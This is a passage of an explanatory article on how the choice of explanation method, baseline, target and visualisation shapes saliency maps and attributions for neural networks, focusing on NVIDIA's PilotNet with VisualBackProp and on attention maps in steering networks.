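# How the choice of method and objective shapes what a neural network explanation shows

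## What an explanation of a neural network is, and what has to be chosen to make one

An explanation of a neural network is a readable account of why the network produced a particular output or what it has learned. It can be a heatmap over a photograph, an altered copy of the photograph that produces a different output, a list of named concepts with numbers beside them, or a written reason. *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems* (Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues, 2021) groups the needs for explanations in self-driving by audience. Engineers look for faults to repair, courts and insurers want to settle who is liable for an accident, and passengers mostly need a reason to trust the car.

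Few networks come with an explanation, so someone has to run a second procedure, the explanation method, which takes the trained network and an input and computes an explanation from them. The method's settings and objective affect the result. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. Each method scored the input features by their importance to a prediction. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means that two methods put the features in the same order and 0 means that their orders are unrelated.

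### Networks, gradients and driving models

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers, each made of neurons that do simple arithmetic. For a camera image, the input numbers are the red, green and blue brightness of every pixel. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a non-linear function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation.

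Many image networks are convolutional. In the design that Zeiler and Fergus studied in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), a layer slides a set of small learned filters across the image and records how strongly each one responds at each place. One filter's responses form a feature map. Later layers do the same to the feature maps of earlier layers, and the last few turn the result into an output, such as a score for each class of object.

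Training adjusts a network's weights in small steps until its outputs on a large set of examples are close to the desired ones. The training algorithm uses a gradient to determine the direction of each step. The partial derivative of an output with respect to a number in the network is the rate at which the output changes when only that number changes, and the gradient is the list of these rates. Backpropagation computes the gradient in one backward pass through the layers. For an explanation, the weights stay fixed and the gradient is taken with respect to the input, so it has one rate for each pixel value.

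An end-to-end driving model is a single trained network that turns sensor data into steering or a planned path; *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) defines it in nearly the same way. The older approach divides the work among separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control, and engineers can inspect what passes between them. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the end-to-end line from ALVINN, which mapped road images to steering commands in the late 1980s, to PilotNet, a convolutional network that learned steering from recordings of human drivers. Current models more often output a trajectory, the sequence of future positions planned for the car. Many also keep structured internal stages, such as an overhead view of the scene, and train them to improve the final plan.

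This makes explanation harder, because a trajectory is a list rather than a single number like a steering angle, and someone has to choose which part of the list to explain. Zablocki and colleagues point out that even for a network that outputs only a steering angle, it is often unclear whether a method explains the perception, the reasoning or the decision, because the same layers do all three.

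### Target and question

The target is the quantity to be explained, such as a steering angle, the score for one class or the activation of one neuron. Changing the target can change what the explanation shows. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across photographs and, for each position, recorded two quantities from the same network: the probability of the correct class and the total activation of one feature map in the top convolutional layer. In a photograph of a car, the feature map responded most strongly to the lettering on the bodywork, but the class probability was most sensitive to the wheel. In a photograph with several objects, the feature map responded to faces, but the class probability depended on the dog.

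Even "the network's confidence that this is a dog" can mean either the raw score for the class or the probability after softmax, a final step that turns the scores for all classes into probabilities that sum to one. The probability of "dog" can go up just because the score for "cat" went down. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the raw score for this reason when they computed images to represent a class.

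Even with a target fixed, people mean different things when they ask for an explanation. They may want to know how sensitive the target is to small changes in the input. They may want to divide the credit for the target's value among the input features. The number each feature receives is called its attribution, and a heatmap of importance over an image is called a saliency map. They may want a counterfactual explanation, which is a small, meaningful change to the input that would change the decision. Or they may want to know what a neuron or layer represents, regardless of the input. Zablocki and colleagues describe saliency methods as answering a "where" question and counterfactuals as answering a "what" question. The objective of an explanation consists of the question and the quantity a method computes to answer it.

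Crediting a network's output to an input feature requires a comparison with the output when that feature is absent. As Sundararajan, Taly and Yan observe in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), people who blame an event on a cause similarly have in mind how things would have gone without it. An image network can't simply leave out a pixel, because every pixel must have some value. The usual substitute is a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of features, such as an all-black image.

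### One function, several explanations

A function small enough to check by hand shows how much depends on these choices. Suppose that a steering network has boiled the road down to two features, each between 0 (absent) and 1 (fully visible). Let x₁ be the visibility of the lane line and x₂ the visibility of the kerb. The target is the network's confidence about where the road ends:

f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

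Either marking is enough for full confidence, so having both adds nothing. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, used a network of this form to illustrate saturation, where an output has reached its maximum and no longer responds. On a road with both markings in plain view, the input is (1, 1) and the output is 1.

The gradient of f is the pair of partial derivatives

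∇f(x) = (∂f/∂x₁, ∂f/∂x₂)

and for an image classifier, Simonyan and colleagues explain, its magnitude picks out the pixels that need the least change to affect the score the most. At (1, 1) the gradient is (0, 0). That is the correct answer to the question of sensitivity: if the lane line faded by a hundredth, the output would not move. It would be a mistake to conclude that the output has nothing to do with the markings.

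Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the feature's value:

xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

In a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of the features, this product is exactly what each feature adds to the sum. Shrikumar and colleagues note that the method has a hidden baseline of all zeros, because it extends the slope at the current input in a straight line back to zero. At (1, 1) the function is flat, so the result is (0, 0) again. This result is correct for the straight-line approximation, but the approximation fails on the way back to zero, because the real function drops once the two markings add up to less than 1.

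Occlusion removes a feature and records the fall in the output:

eᵢ = f(x) − f(x without feature i)

The output is f(0, 1) = 1 without the lane line and f(1, 0) = 1 without the kerb, so both features score 0. These scores are also right, because either feature alone is enough to keep the output at 1. Removing both gives f(0, 0) = 0, a drop of 1. A grey square wide enough to cover both the line and the kerb would therefore produce a strong signal, while a square that covers only one of them would produce none, so the size of the square also affects the picture.

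Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, adds up the gradient along a straight path from a baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Let the baseline be an empty road, x′ = (0, 0). The path then runs through the points (α, α) as α goes from 0 to 1. Until α reaches 0.5, the markings add up to less than 1 and both derivatives equal 1; after that, both are 0. Each integral is therefore 0.5, and the attributions are (0.5, 0.5). They sum to 1, which is f(1, 1) − f(0, 0). Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the attributions always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property they call completeness. For a real network, the integral is approximated by a sum over 20 to 300 points, and checking how closely the attributions satisfy completeness helps show whether that was enough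 points.

If the baseline is instead a road with a kerb and no lane line, x′ = (0, 1), the output is already 1 all along the path, so both derivatives are 0 and the attributions are (0, 0). These attributions are also complete, since f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) = 0. The choice of baseline determines what the network's confidence is compared with. With the empty road as baseline, the attributions explain why the network is more confident than it would be with neither marking, and the two markings share the credit. The network is no more confident with both markings than with the kerb alone, so neither marking gets any credit when the kerbed road is the baseline.

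The straight path is also a choice. If the lane line appears first and the kerb second, the line gets all the credit, (1, 0), and in the opposite order the kerb does. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that only the straight path always treats interchangeable features alike, but they concede that averaging over several paths is a reasonable alternative. For min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, at (1, 3) with a baseline of zero, their method gives x₁ all the credit, while averaging splits it equally between the features. They call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

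A counterfactual explanation comes from a search. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) the search is for an input x′ that solves

arg min over x′, max over λ, of λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x′ is the altered input (no longer a baseline), y′ is the desired output, and d measures the distance from the original input. The squared term pulls the output towards y′, and the distance term keeps the change small. The algorithm raises λ until the output is close enough to y′.

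Suppose the car slows down when f falls below 0.5. The markings must then add up to less than 0.5, and since neither can go below 0, both have to change. Which change counts as smallest depends on d. If d is squared distance, the smallest change fades both markings to just under 0.25. If d adds up the changes, every way of fading the markings to the same total gives the same distance, so wiping out the line and fading the kerb to just under 0.5 is as good an explanation as fading both equally.

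The search also has to stay among possible inputs. Setting the lane line to −0.6 would let it leave the kerb unchanged, but no road has a lane line of −0.6. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* gives a real example. In a network that predicted law students' grades, race could only be 0 or 1, but the search produced values such as 0.3 and −0.4.

The table compares these results with those for a second road, where both markings have faded. The first number in each pair is for the lane line.

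| | Both markings clear, (1, 1) | Both faded, (0.3, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 0.7 |
| Gradient | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (0, 0) | (0.3, 0.4) |
| Occlusion, one feature at a time | (0, 0) | (0.3, 0.4) |
| Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.3, 0.4) |
| Integrated Gradients from (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0.3, −0.6) |
| Change that brings the output below 0.5 | both features must change | either feature alone is enough |

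On the faded road, the function slopes straight down to zero, and three methods with quite different formulas agree exactly. When they disagree, it is only because the function bends where x₁ + x₂ = 1. A real network can bend at every ReLU, so we can't count on the methods agreeing there.

None of this shows what the network represents inside. Shrikumar and colleagues' network has one hidden neuron, ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), and subtracts its activation from 1. That neuron measures a shortage of markings, and its activation at (1, 1) is 0. A different network could have two hidden neurons, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and subtract the second from the first. These neurons measure the total and the surplus, and their activations at (1, 1) are 2 and 1. The two networks have the same output for every possible road, so every row of the table is the same for both. Sundararajan and colleagues regard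 this as a virtue, which they call "implementation invariance", and require it of any attribution method. So someone who wants to know how a network reaches its output needs a different kind of method.

### Picking a baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and gives an output close to zero. They use a black image for object recognition, but say that an image of pure noise would also qualify. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that the user ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" They used the black background for handwritten digits. For DNA sequences, where a blank made little sense, they used either the average frequencies of the four letters or shuffled copies of the sequence.

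A bad choice of baseline can do harm. *Saliency Cards* (Boggust, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of X-rays, where black pixels can mark a fracture. Integrated Gradients multiplies by the difference between each pixel and its baseline value, (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), which is zero at every black pixel when the baseline is black. The black pixels that mark the fracture therefore get no attribution, however much the network's output depends on them.

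Sarpong and Commey generalise the point by describing every attribution method of this family through five specifications: what absence means, what to compare with, which path to take between the two, which nearby inputs count as local, and what quantity to preserve when passing credit back through the layers. They argue that when two methods disagree, the question of which is correct is usually ill-posed, because the methods define importance differently. The arithmetic in the worked example supports this. A method can still fail to answer a user's definite question because it computes something else, and mathematical proofs show that this happens.

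### From numbers to a picture

An attribution method produces numbers, often several for each pixel, and somebody must choose how to turn them into colours. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value over the three colour channels, so their maps show how strongly each pixel affects the score but not in which direction. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found absolute values clearer for photographs of everyday objects, where the same kind of object may be lighter or darker than its background. They preferred to keep the sign for white digits on a black background.

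Dropping the sign of an attribution can lose important information, because the sign shows whether a feature raises or lowers the output. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina, and coloured positive attributions green and negative ones red. The rim of each lesion was positive and the interior negative, so they concluded that the network relies on the boundary. Absolute values would have highlighted both the rim and the interior. In the table above, the kerb's −0.6 would become the largest positive number in its pair, and a viewer would think the kerb raises the output most, when it actually lowers the output because it is fainter than in the baseline.

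Smilkov and colleagues list other such decisions. A few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest, so the map may be almost entirely black unless the colour scale is capped, for instance at the 99th percentile. Multiplying the map by the image makes it sharper, but some of that sharpness may come from the image itself. The multiplication also sets the map to zero wherever a pixel's value is 0, so the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

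Their own contribution is smoothing. They add random noise to the image, compute the gradient map M, repeat this n times and take the average:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise)

SmoothGrad got the maps it preferred by averaging the slopes over about 50 copies of the image, each with added noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range. Smoothing is meant to give a cleaner picture, but it also changes what the map shows, from the slope at one image to the average slope over its neighbourhood. It would do little for the road at (1, 1), because noise of that size almost never brings the markings below the bend.

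### Faithfulness and plausibility

Smilkov and colleagues said they judged their maps by eye and preferred those that highlighted the object rather than the background. They also acknowledged that the speckle in an unsmoothed map might accurately reflect what the network does.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what produced the network's output, and plausibility is how convincing it looks to people. An explanation can have either without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg think the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, as when a judge relies on a convincing but false account of why a program rated a defendant likely to reoffend. Their follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*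 (2020), treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking, since anyone who already knew how the network worked would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations improve people's decisions does not help either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random content words in a text whenever the network is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the network and would do better at their task, although the highlighted words had nothing to do with the network's output.

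An explanation usually can't be checked against the correct one, because the correct one isn't available. In an example from the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, a network labels a photograph of ramen "soup bowl". One method highlights the eggs, the meat and the area around the chopsticks, and another highlights the eggs and the upper part of the bowl. The network may have used either combination, and nobody knows which. Outlines that people draw around objects don't settle such cases, because they record what the network ought to use. Sundararajan and colleagues argued from axioms because they could not think of an experiment that would distinguish errors of the method from errors of the network, or either of them from the side effects of altering the image.

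Researchers have tried to build the missing correct answers artificially. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish the features that determine the correct label from the features that influence the network. They want explanations to match the features that influence the network, even when it relies on a spurious clue. They use synthetic data from which they can delete a part, such as a bird's wings, without leaving a visible hole. The correct answer for that part is the network's output with it minus the output without it.

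Deleting a feature cleanly is a real improvement over covering it with a grey square. But the score still comes from the occlusion formula, which gives each road marking 0 at (1, 1). A benchmark that compared attributions with that score would count the (0.5, 0.5) from Integrated Gradients as an error, although it correctly answers a different question. Tests that remove the highest-scoring pixels from real images have the same problem when one feature can stand in for another. Jacovi and Goldberg trace such tests to an assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently, and they decline to endorse it.

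They propose asking how faithful a method is for a given network, task or region of inputs, and whether that is enough for the purpose, rather than asking whether it is faithful, yes or no. An explanation is much simpler than the network it describes, so it must be wrong for some inputs, and a determined critic will always find such an input. They leave open how to measure the degree of faithfulness.

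Boggust and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same loss of information. They treat a saliency method as an abstraction of a network's behaviour. A complete account would amount to a printout of the weights, which nobody could read, so every method has to discard something and should be judged by whether a particular user can do without it. They consider faithfulness too broad a goal and replace it with ten narrower attributes in three groups: how the method computes its result, how the result responds to changes in the network or the data, and how people perceive it.

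The people interviewed wanted different things. A radiologist distrusted methods with a random element because their highlights can shift slightly between runs, and a small area of a scan can decide a diagnosis. A developer looking for spurious clues welcomed the randomness because repeated runs might reveal several of them. An early version of the work reports that radiologists may even be better off with a noisy map, because they are used to reading through noise and could take a clean map as a sign of certainty.

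This is a better guide to choosing a method than a single score would be, but it also makes it easier to excuse a map that merely pleases its viewers. Boggust and colleagues guard against that with an attribute they call perceptual correspondence, which concerns whether the signal a viewer perceives is actually in the map. They found that few papers had tried to measure it.

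## Highlighting what steers NVIDIA's PilotNet

Engineers at NVIDIA wanted to see which parts of the road their steering network, PilotNet, was using as it drove. They built a saliency method called VisualBackProp and displayed its maps on a monitor in the test car. Later they checked the maps by moving parts of the camera image and recording how the steering changed. The maps looked sensible, and the check supported them. But the method never uses the steering output, or any of the layers that turn visual features into steering, so it isn't obvious why it should work.

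### The network and its monitor

Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, trained the original network to convert pixels from one front-facing camera directly into a steering command. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) describes its layers. A fixed first layer normalises the image, and five convolutional layers follow. The first three use 5×5 filters that move two pixels at a time, and the last two use 3×3 filters that move one pixel at a time. These feed three fully connected layers, in which every neuron takes input from every neuron in the layer before. The engineers meant the convolutional layers to extract features and the fully connected layers to act as the controller, but training adjusts all of them together, so there is no hard boundary between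 the two jobs.

The output is a single number, 1/r, where r is the car's turning radius in metres. On a straight road r is infinite, so 1/r is 0, and on a bend with a 50-metre radius it is 0.02. The same steering-wheel angle turns different cars by different amounts, and *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) notes that the inverse turning radius avoids this dependence on the car's geometry.

The human drivers whose recordings trained PilotNet rarely drifted far from the middle of the lane, so the engineers added altered images that imitated a car off centre or pointing the wrong way, and paired them with steering that would bring it back. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports that in early training the engineers imitated a car pointing the wrong way by shifting every pixel left or right by the same amount. This matters for the test of the maps because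 it taught the network to change its steering when the image shifts sideways.

The engineers hoped a saliency map would help them improve the system and give people reason to trust it. The map had to keep up with live video on the car's own computer, so Bojarski, Choromanska and colleagues (2016), in *VisualBackProp*, required it to take less computation than a forward pass, the single run through the layers that produces the steering command. This requirement rules out occlusion, which needs a new forward pass for every position of the grey square, and Integrated Gradients, which needs at least 20 gradients.

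### From feature maps to a mask

VisualBackProp rests on an intuition about depth. The deeper a convolutional layer is, the less its feature maps should contain that is irrelevant to the output, but the coarser they are. Shallow layers have fine detail and respond to a great deal that doesn't matter. The method uses the deep maps as stencils for the shallow ones, and it needs only the activations that the forward pass has already computed:

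1. Average all the feature maps in each convolutional layer, after the ReLU, to get one map per layer.
2. Scale the last layer's averaged map up to the size of the map below it. To do this, copy each value into every position that the filter covered, and add the copies where they overlap.
3. Multiply the scaled-up map, position by position, by the averaged map of the layer below.
4. Scale the product up and multiply again, layer by layer, until the result is as large as the input image.
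5. Rescale the result to run from 0 to 1.

In a one-dimensional example, the last layer's averaged map is [2, 0] and the map below it is [1, 3, 5, 1], with a filter two positions wide that moves two positions at a time. Scaling up the last layer's map gives [2, 2, 0, 0], and multiplying by the lower map gives [2, 6, 0, 0], or [0.33, 1, 0, 0] after rescaling. The lower layer's strongest response, the 5 in the third position, becomes 0 because nothing above it was active.

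Often this is what an engineer would want. If a patch of rough asphalt activates an early layer and nothing deeper, it should not appear in the map. Bojarski and colleagues consider it an advantage that a path through an inactive neuron adds nothing to the map, since it adds nothing to the last layer's activations either. But weights can be negative, and the 5 may be why the neuron above it is inactive. Suppose that neuron multiplies the third position by −1 and the fourth by 2. Its sum is −5 + 2 = −3, which the ReLU turns into 0. Without the 5, its activation would be 2, and the car might steer differently.

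The two small road networks from the previous section show the same problem in a whole network. When both markings are clear, the first network's only hidden neuron is inactive, so VisualBackProp would produce a blank map. Both hidden neurons in the second network are active, so the map would mark both the lane line and the kerb. Since the two networks have the same output on every road, VisualBackProp lacks the implementation invariance that Sundararajan and colleagues require. That isn't necessarily a flaw in a method meant to look inside the network, but a map of active neurons leaves out whatever the network does by keeping neurons inactive.

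*Deep Steering* (2017), which applies the method to another driving model, would keep the 5 because it adds the lower layer's averaged map back after each multiplication. In the example, this gives [2, 6, 0, 0] + [1, 3, 5, 1] = [3, 9, 5, 1], so the third position rises from 0 to 5, the second-highest value. Adding the map back would also restore the asphalt.

### Activity without steering

The calculation starts at the last convolutional layer and works backwards. It doesn't use the fully connected layers or the steering command. If someone filled those layers with random weights, or flipped the sign of the output so that the car turned left instead of right, the map for any image would stay the same.

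A map of activity can therefore badly misrepresent influence. Suppose the last convolutional layer has two feature maps, one with an activation of 1 at the lane line and the other with an activation of 9 at a tree. The fully connected layers multiply the first by 1 and the second by 0, so the steering depends on the lane line alone. Averaging the maps gives 0.5 at the lane line and 4.5 at the tree, so the tree enters the rest of the visualization's calculation nine times as strong as the lane line.

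The omission mattered more as PilotNet developed. Bojarski and colleagues report that by 2020 the network produced seven trajectories at once, including staying in lane, changing lanes to either side and taking an exit, and that a separate navigation system chose between them. All seven share the same convolutional layers, and the signal that specifies the manoeuvre enters only at the second fully connected layer. The monitor's saliency map comes from the shared layers, so it is the same for all seven trajectories and can't show a passenger why the leftward path goes where it does.

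There is still reason to expect some connection with steering. Training changes the convolutional layers only in ways that reduce the steering error, so they should tend to learn features that help to steer. The *VisualBackProp* paper illustrates this with maps of one image at six points in training, from a tenth of a pass through the data to 32 passes, in which the lane markings gradually emerge. But nothing in the method checks whether this tendency holds for a particular image.

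### The argument from flow

The 2016 paper also offers a mathematical justification, and Bojarski and colleagues say that to their knowledge earlier visualisation methods had no such guarantees. They deliberately avoid gradients, because a gradient can be large where the actual contribution is small. They picture the network as a system of pipes instead. Each pixel sends a flow along every path that leads to the last convolutional layer, and each connection multiplies the flow by its weight. In a network without biases, the contribution of a pixel X with value v(X) is

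φ(X) = v(X) × Σ (product of the weights along a path)

where the sum runs over all paths from X to the last convolutional layer. A bias drains off part of the flow at a neuron, and the full definition corrects each weight for that loss. The paper then proves that VisualBackProp computes

φ_VBP(X) = c × v(X) × Σ (product of the activations along a path)

with the same constant c for every pixel. The two formulas have the same shape, but the second has activations where the first has weights.

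That is a large substitution. Take two pixels of value 1 that feed one neuron with weights 3 and −1 and no bias, so that the neuron's activation is 2. The first formula gives the pixels contributions of 3 and −1. The second gives them equal contributions, because each pixel has a single path and both paths end at the same neuron. Bojarski and colleagues argue that the gap is small in practice when the filters are small, since each pixel then has few paths. But even with one path per pixel, the second formula doesn't show that the second pixel lowers the activation. Their better defence is that, they say, their experiments showed no difference between this method and a slower version that could compute the exact contributions.

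Even the exact version would measure each pixel's contribution to the last convolutional layer. The proof has nothing to say about the steering command.

The paper's comparison with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) bears more directly on steering, because LRP starts from the network's output. It divides the output's value among the neurons of the previous layer and repeats this layer by layer back to the pixels, keeping the total constant. If the two methods agree, that is some evidence that the active regions are also the ones that matter for steering. Bojarski and colleagues trained two steering networks, each with ten convolutional layers, on 190,000 images from Udacity's public set of driving recordings. They compared the maps from both methods side by side for a selection of test images and judged them "very similar".

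The comparison between VisualBackProp and LRP relied on judgment by eye of a handful of frames, with no score for how similar the maps were. LRP is also an explanation method with its own design choices, so the two could agree and both be wrong. The evidence that VisualBackProp is faster is much stronger. On the same graphics card, it averaged 2.0 milliseconds per map, compared with 24.6 milliseconds for LRP.

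Some of the pictures are still informative. In one pair of consecutive frames, the left lane marking disappears and the highlight moves to the right one. In another scene, with horizontal lines painted on the road, both networks' maps leave those lines dark, but one highlights the lane markings and the other highlights the surrounding cars. The network whose map highlights the cars had a taller field of view but was otherwise much like the first. Someone who saw only the first map might have assumed that any competent steering network would look for the lane markings.

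### Moving the highlighted pixels

In 2017 Bojarski and colleagues directly tested whether the objects highlighted in the maps controlled the steering, because they accepted that their convincing examples showed only plausibility. In those examples, the maps marked lane lines, the lower parts of parked cars on a street without markings, and the grass at the edge of a road, but left out the nearly horizontal line of a pedestrian crossing. One map highlighted a half-hidden construction vehicle of a kind that, to the engineers' knowledge, had never appeared in the training data.

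The engineers divided each image into two parts. The salient part held every pixel where the map exceeded a threshold, plus a 30-pixel margin, and the background held the rest. They then made three kinds of altered image by shifting only the salient part sideways, only the background, or the whole image. They ran PilotNet on each altered image and plotted the median change in 1/r over 200 images for each size of shift.

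Shifting the salient part of the image changed the steering in proportion to the distance shifted, and by nearly as much as shifting the whole image. Shifting the background had a much smaller effect. They concluded that the method "does indeed find the most important regions in the image for determining steering".

This test is much better evidence than the maps themselves because it changes the image and measures the effect on the steering output. The altered image passes through the fully connected layers, which VisualBackProp skips. If the convolutional layers had responded to trees that the fully connected layers did not use, shifting the highlighted trees would not have changed the steering. So for a typical image in the sample, most of what determined PilotNet's steering was somewhere inside the widened regions.

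How well that result supports the map depends on how wide those regions were. The engineers added the margin because neurons in the higher layers respond to large areas of the input, and they chose 30 pixels by trial. Early versions of PilotNet took images of 209 by 65 pixels, according to the 2020 account by Bojarski and colleagues. If the margin was 30 pixels at that scale, a single highlighted pixel would grow into a patch 61 pixels across, almost the full height of the image. The widened regions could then cover most of the road, and sliding most of the road will change the steering regardless of what the map highlighted. The 2017 paper doesn't report what share of the image the regions covered. The test also didn't compare the map with any alternative, such as regions of the same area chosen at random or by LRP, which would have been useful.

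Cutting out part of an image and sliding it also leaves seams, which no real road has. NVIDIA later found that image artifacts could affect PilotNet's steering. Its simulator warped recorded video to show what the camera would have seen from a slightly different position, and the warping bent poles and other upright objects. In mid-2019, new versions of PilotNet kept scoring better in the simulator while their driving on real roads became less stable. The networks were steering by the distortions, some of them too subtle for people to see. The clue was that networks trained only to stay in their lane were making perfect lane changes in simulation, because the distortions showed the path of the human driver who had recorded the video.

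Seams probably don't explain the main result of the shift test. Sliding the salient part ten pixels to the right creates seams along the same outline, and of the same size, as sliding the background ten pixels to the left. If PilotNet had been responding to the seams, both edits should have changed the steering by similar amounts, but they didn't. The seams may still have made either effect larger or smaller.

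A sideways shift also tests only one kind of influence. PilotNet had learned to correct for shifted images, so the test shows which pixels the network uses to locate the road. A feature that affects steering through its brightness would have little effect on the test result, because moving it ten pixels to the left doesn't change its brightness. Lighting could affect PilotNet's driving. The engineers tuned the network on a closed course during a rainy spell while preparing a demonstration for a 2017 trade show in Las Vegas. It drove worse once the sun came out, and they had to retrain it on the spot with data that included different lighting.

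The experiment also shifted all the salient regions together, so it can't show whether the construction vehicle affected the steering or was only in the same image as a lane line that did. The median over 200 images describes the typical scene, and it could stay the same even if the opposite were true in unusual scenes, where an engineer most needs to know what the network is using.

### Later use and later tests

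NVIDIA's in-car monitor still showed the map in bright green in 2020. Bojarski and colleagues list the map among their tools for finding hidden bugs, because a network with a mistake in its design or training will often appear to work.

Other researchers adopted VisualBackProp because it was fast. *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) used its maps to train a second network that predicts when PilotNet will make a steering error. Chen, Yoon and Shao (2019), in *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning*, used them to recognise road scenes unlike those in the training data. A map can be useful for either purpose without being faithful, as long as it looks different when something is wrong.

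Faithfulness matters more when researchers use the maps to compare networks. *Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses* (2024) did so for steering networks with a recurrent part, which carries information from one video frame to the next. Farsang and Grosu (2026), in *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models*, compared nine such designs, each with 19 recurrent neurons that turned the output of a convolutional part into a steering angle. From the maps, they conclude that one common design, the LSTM, uses irrelevant parts of the image to steer. But VisualBackProp covers only the convolutional part, and the recurrent neurons, which compute the steering angle, may give those regions no weight. Farsang and Grosu explain that the recurrent part shapes the convolutional features during training, which is the same indirect link that PilotNet's maps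 depend on. They also prefer designs whose maps change little when they add noise to the image. This shows that the features are stable, but not that the steering uses them.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced the now-standard tests for this kind of gap, which randomise a network's weights or its training labels and check whether the maps change. Nobody appears to have published a systematic test of this kind for VisualBackProp, but randomising PilotNet's fully connected layers would certainly wreck the steering and leave every map unchanged.

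The closest thing to such a test is a check that Chen and colleagues call preliminary. They trained one network on real steering angles and another on random ones, then compared their maps for a single image from a model car's track. Only the map from the network trained on real angles highlighted the edges of the road. This suggests that the maps depend on what the convolutional layers have learned, at least in that image, but the check can't show whether they also reflect how the controller uses what those layers detect.

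No single method has replaced VisualBackProp. Many newer driving models scale image regions by learned weights, which can serve as a map, though not always a readable one. *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models* (2024) reports that one leading model's activation maps were "far from human-readable" even when it drove perfectly, and proposes training the model to focus on vehicles, pedestrians, signs and lane markings. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) breaks a planner's internal activations into separate features that people can try to name. It also uses relevance maps but warns that they may be deceptive.

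## Attention maps in a steering network, before and after a causal test

VisualBackProp computes its maps from a finished network, and they have no effect on how it steers. Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, built the map into the steering network. Their network multiplies each region of the image by a learned weight before it computes the steering, and the heatmap of those weights is its attention map. A region with a weight near zero can contribute almost nothing to the steering, but a large weight doesn't guarantee that a region contributes much. When Kim and Canny blacked out the highlighted regions one at a time, more than half of them didn't matter by their test.

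### How the network weights an image

The network begins with five convolutional layers based on PilotNet's design. They turn an image of 80 by 160 pixels into a grid of 10 by 20 locations, with 64 numbers at each. A small trained layer, f, gives every location a score, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

αₜᵢ = exp(f(xₜᵢ, hₜ₋₁)) / Σⱼ exp(f(xₜⱼ, hₜ₋₁))

Here xₜᵢ is the list of 64 numbers at location i in video frame t, and hₜ₋₁ is the state that an LSTM, a recurrent network, carries over from the previous frame. The weights are all positive and sum to 1 in each frame, so a location can gain weight only if others lose some.

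The network multiplies each location's list by its weight. It then uses all 200 weighted lists, together with the LSTM's state, to predict 1/r, the inverse turning radius, which PilotNet also predicts. Earlier attention models summed the weighted lists into a single list. Kim and Canny kept them separate, which preserves their positions in the image, and report that this made the steering significantly more accurate.

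Separate lists also let the later layers undo the attention weights. Suppose a lane line has an attention weight of 0.01 and a tree has 0.02, and the later layers multiply the lane line's features by 5 and the tree's by 1. If the features are equally strong, the lane line contributes 0.05 and the tree 0.02, although the tree is twice as bright on the map.

The map is also less precise than it looks. Each location appears as a square eight pixels wide, but the convolutional layers compute the features there from a patch more than 50 pixels wide. A square on a car may therefore be bright because of the lane line beside it.

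Kim and Canny expected attention maps to highlight some irrelevant regions. Road signs often stand among trees and bushes, so the network has to pass the foliage on to later layers, which determine whether it contains a sign. On this account, an attention map marks regions that may be relevant, some of which will turn out to be irrelevant.

### One penalty, three maps

Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the network is doing. Kim and Canny's loss has two parts:

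loss = Σₜ |uₜ − ûₜ| + λ Σᵢ (1 − Σₜ αₜᵢ)

The first part adds up the steering errors, where uₜ is the human driver's inverse turning radius and ûₜ is the network's. The second is a penalty meant to spread attention over more of the image, and the coefficient λ sets its strength.

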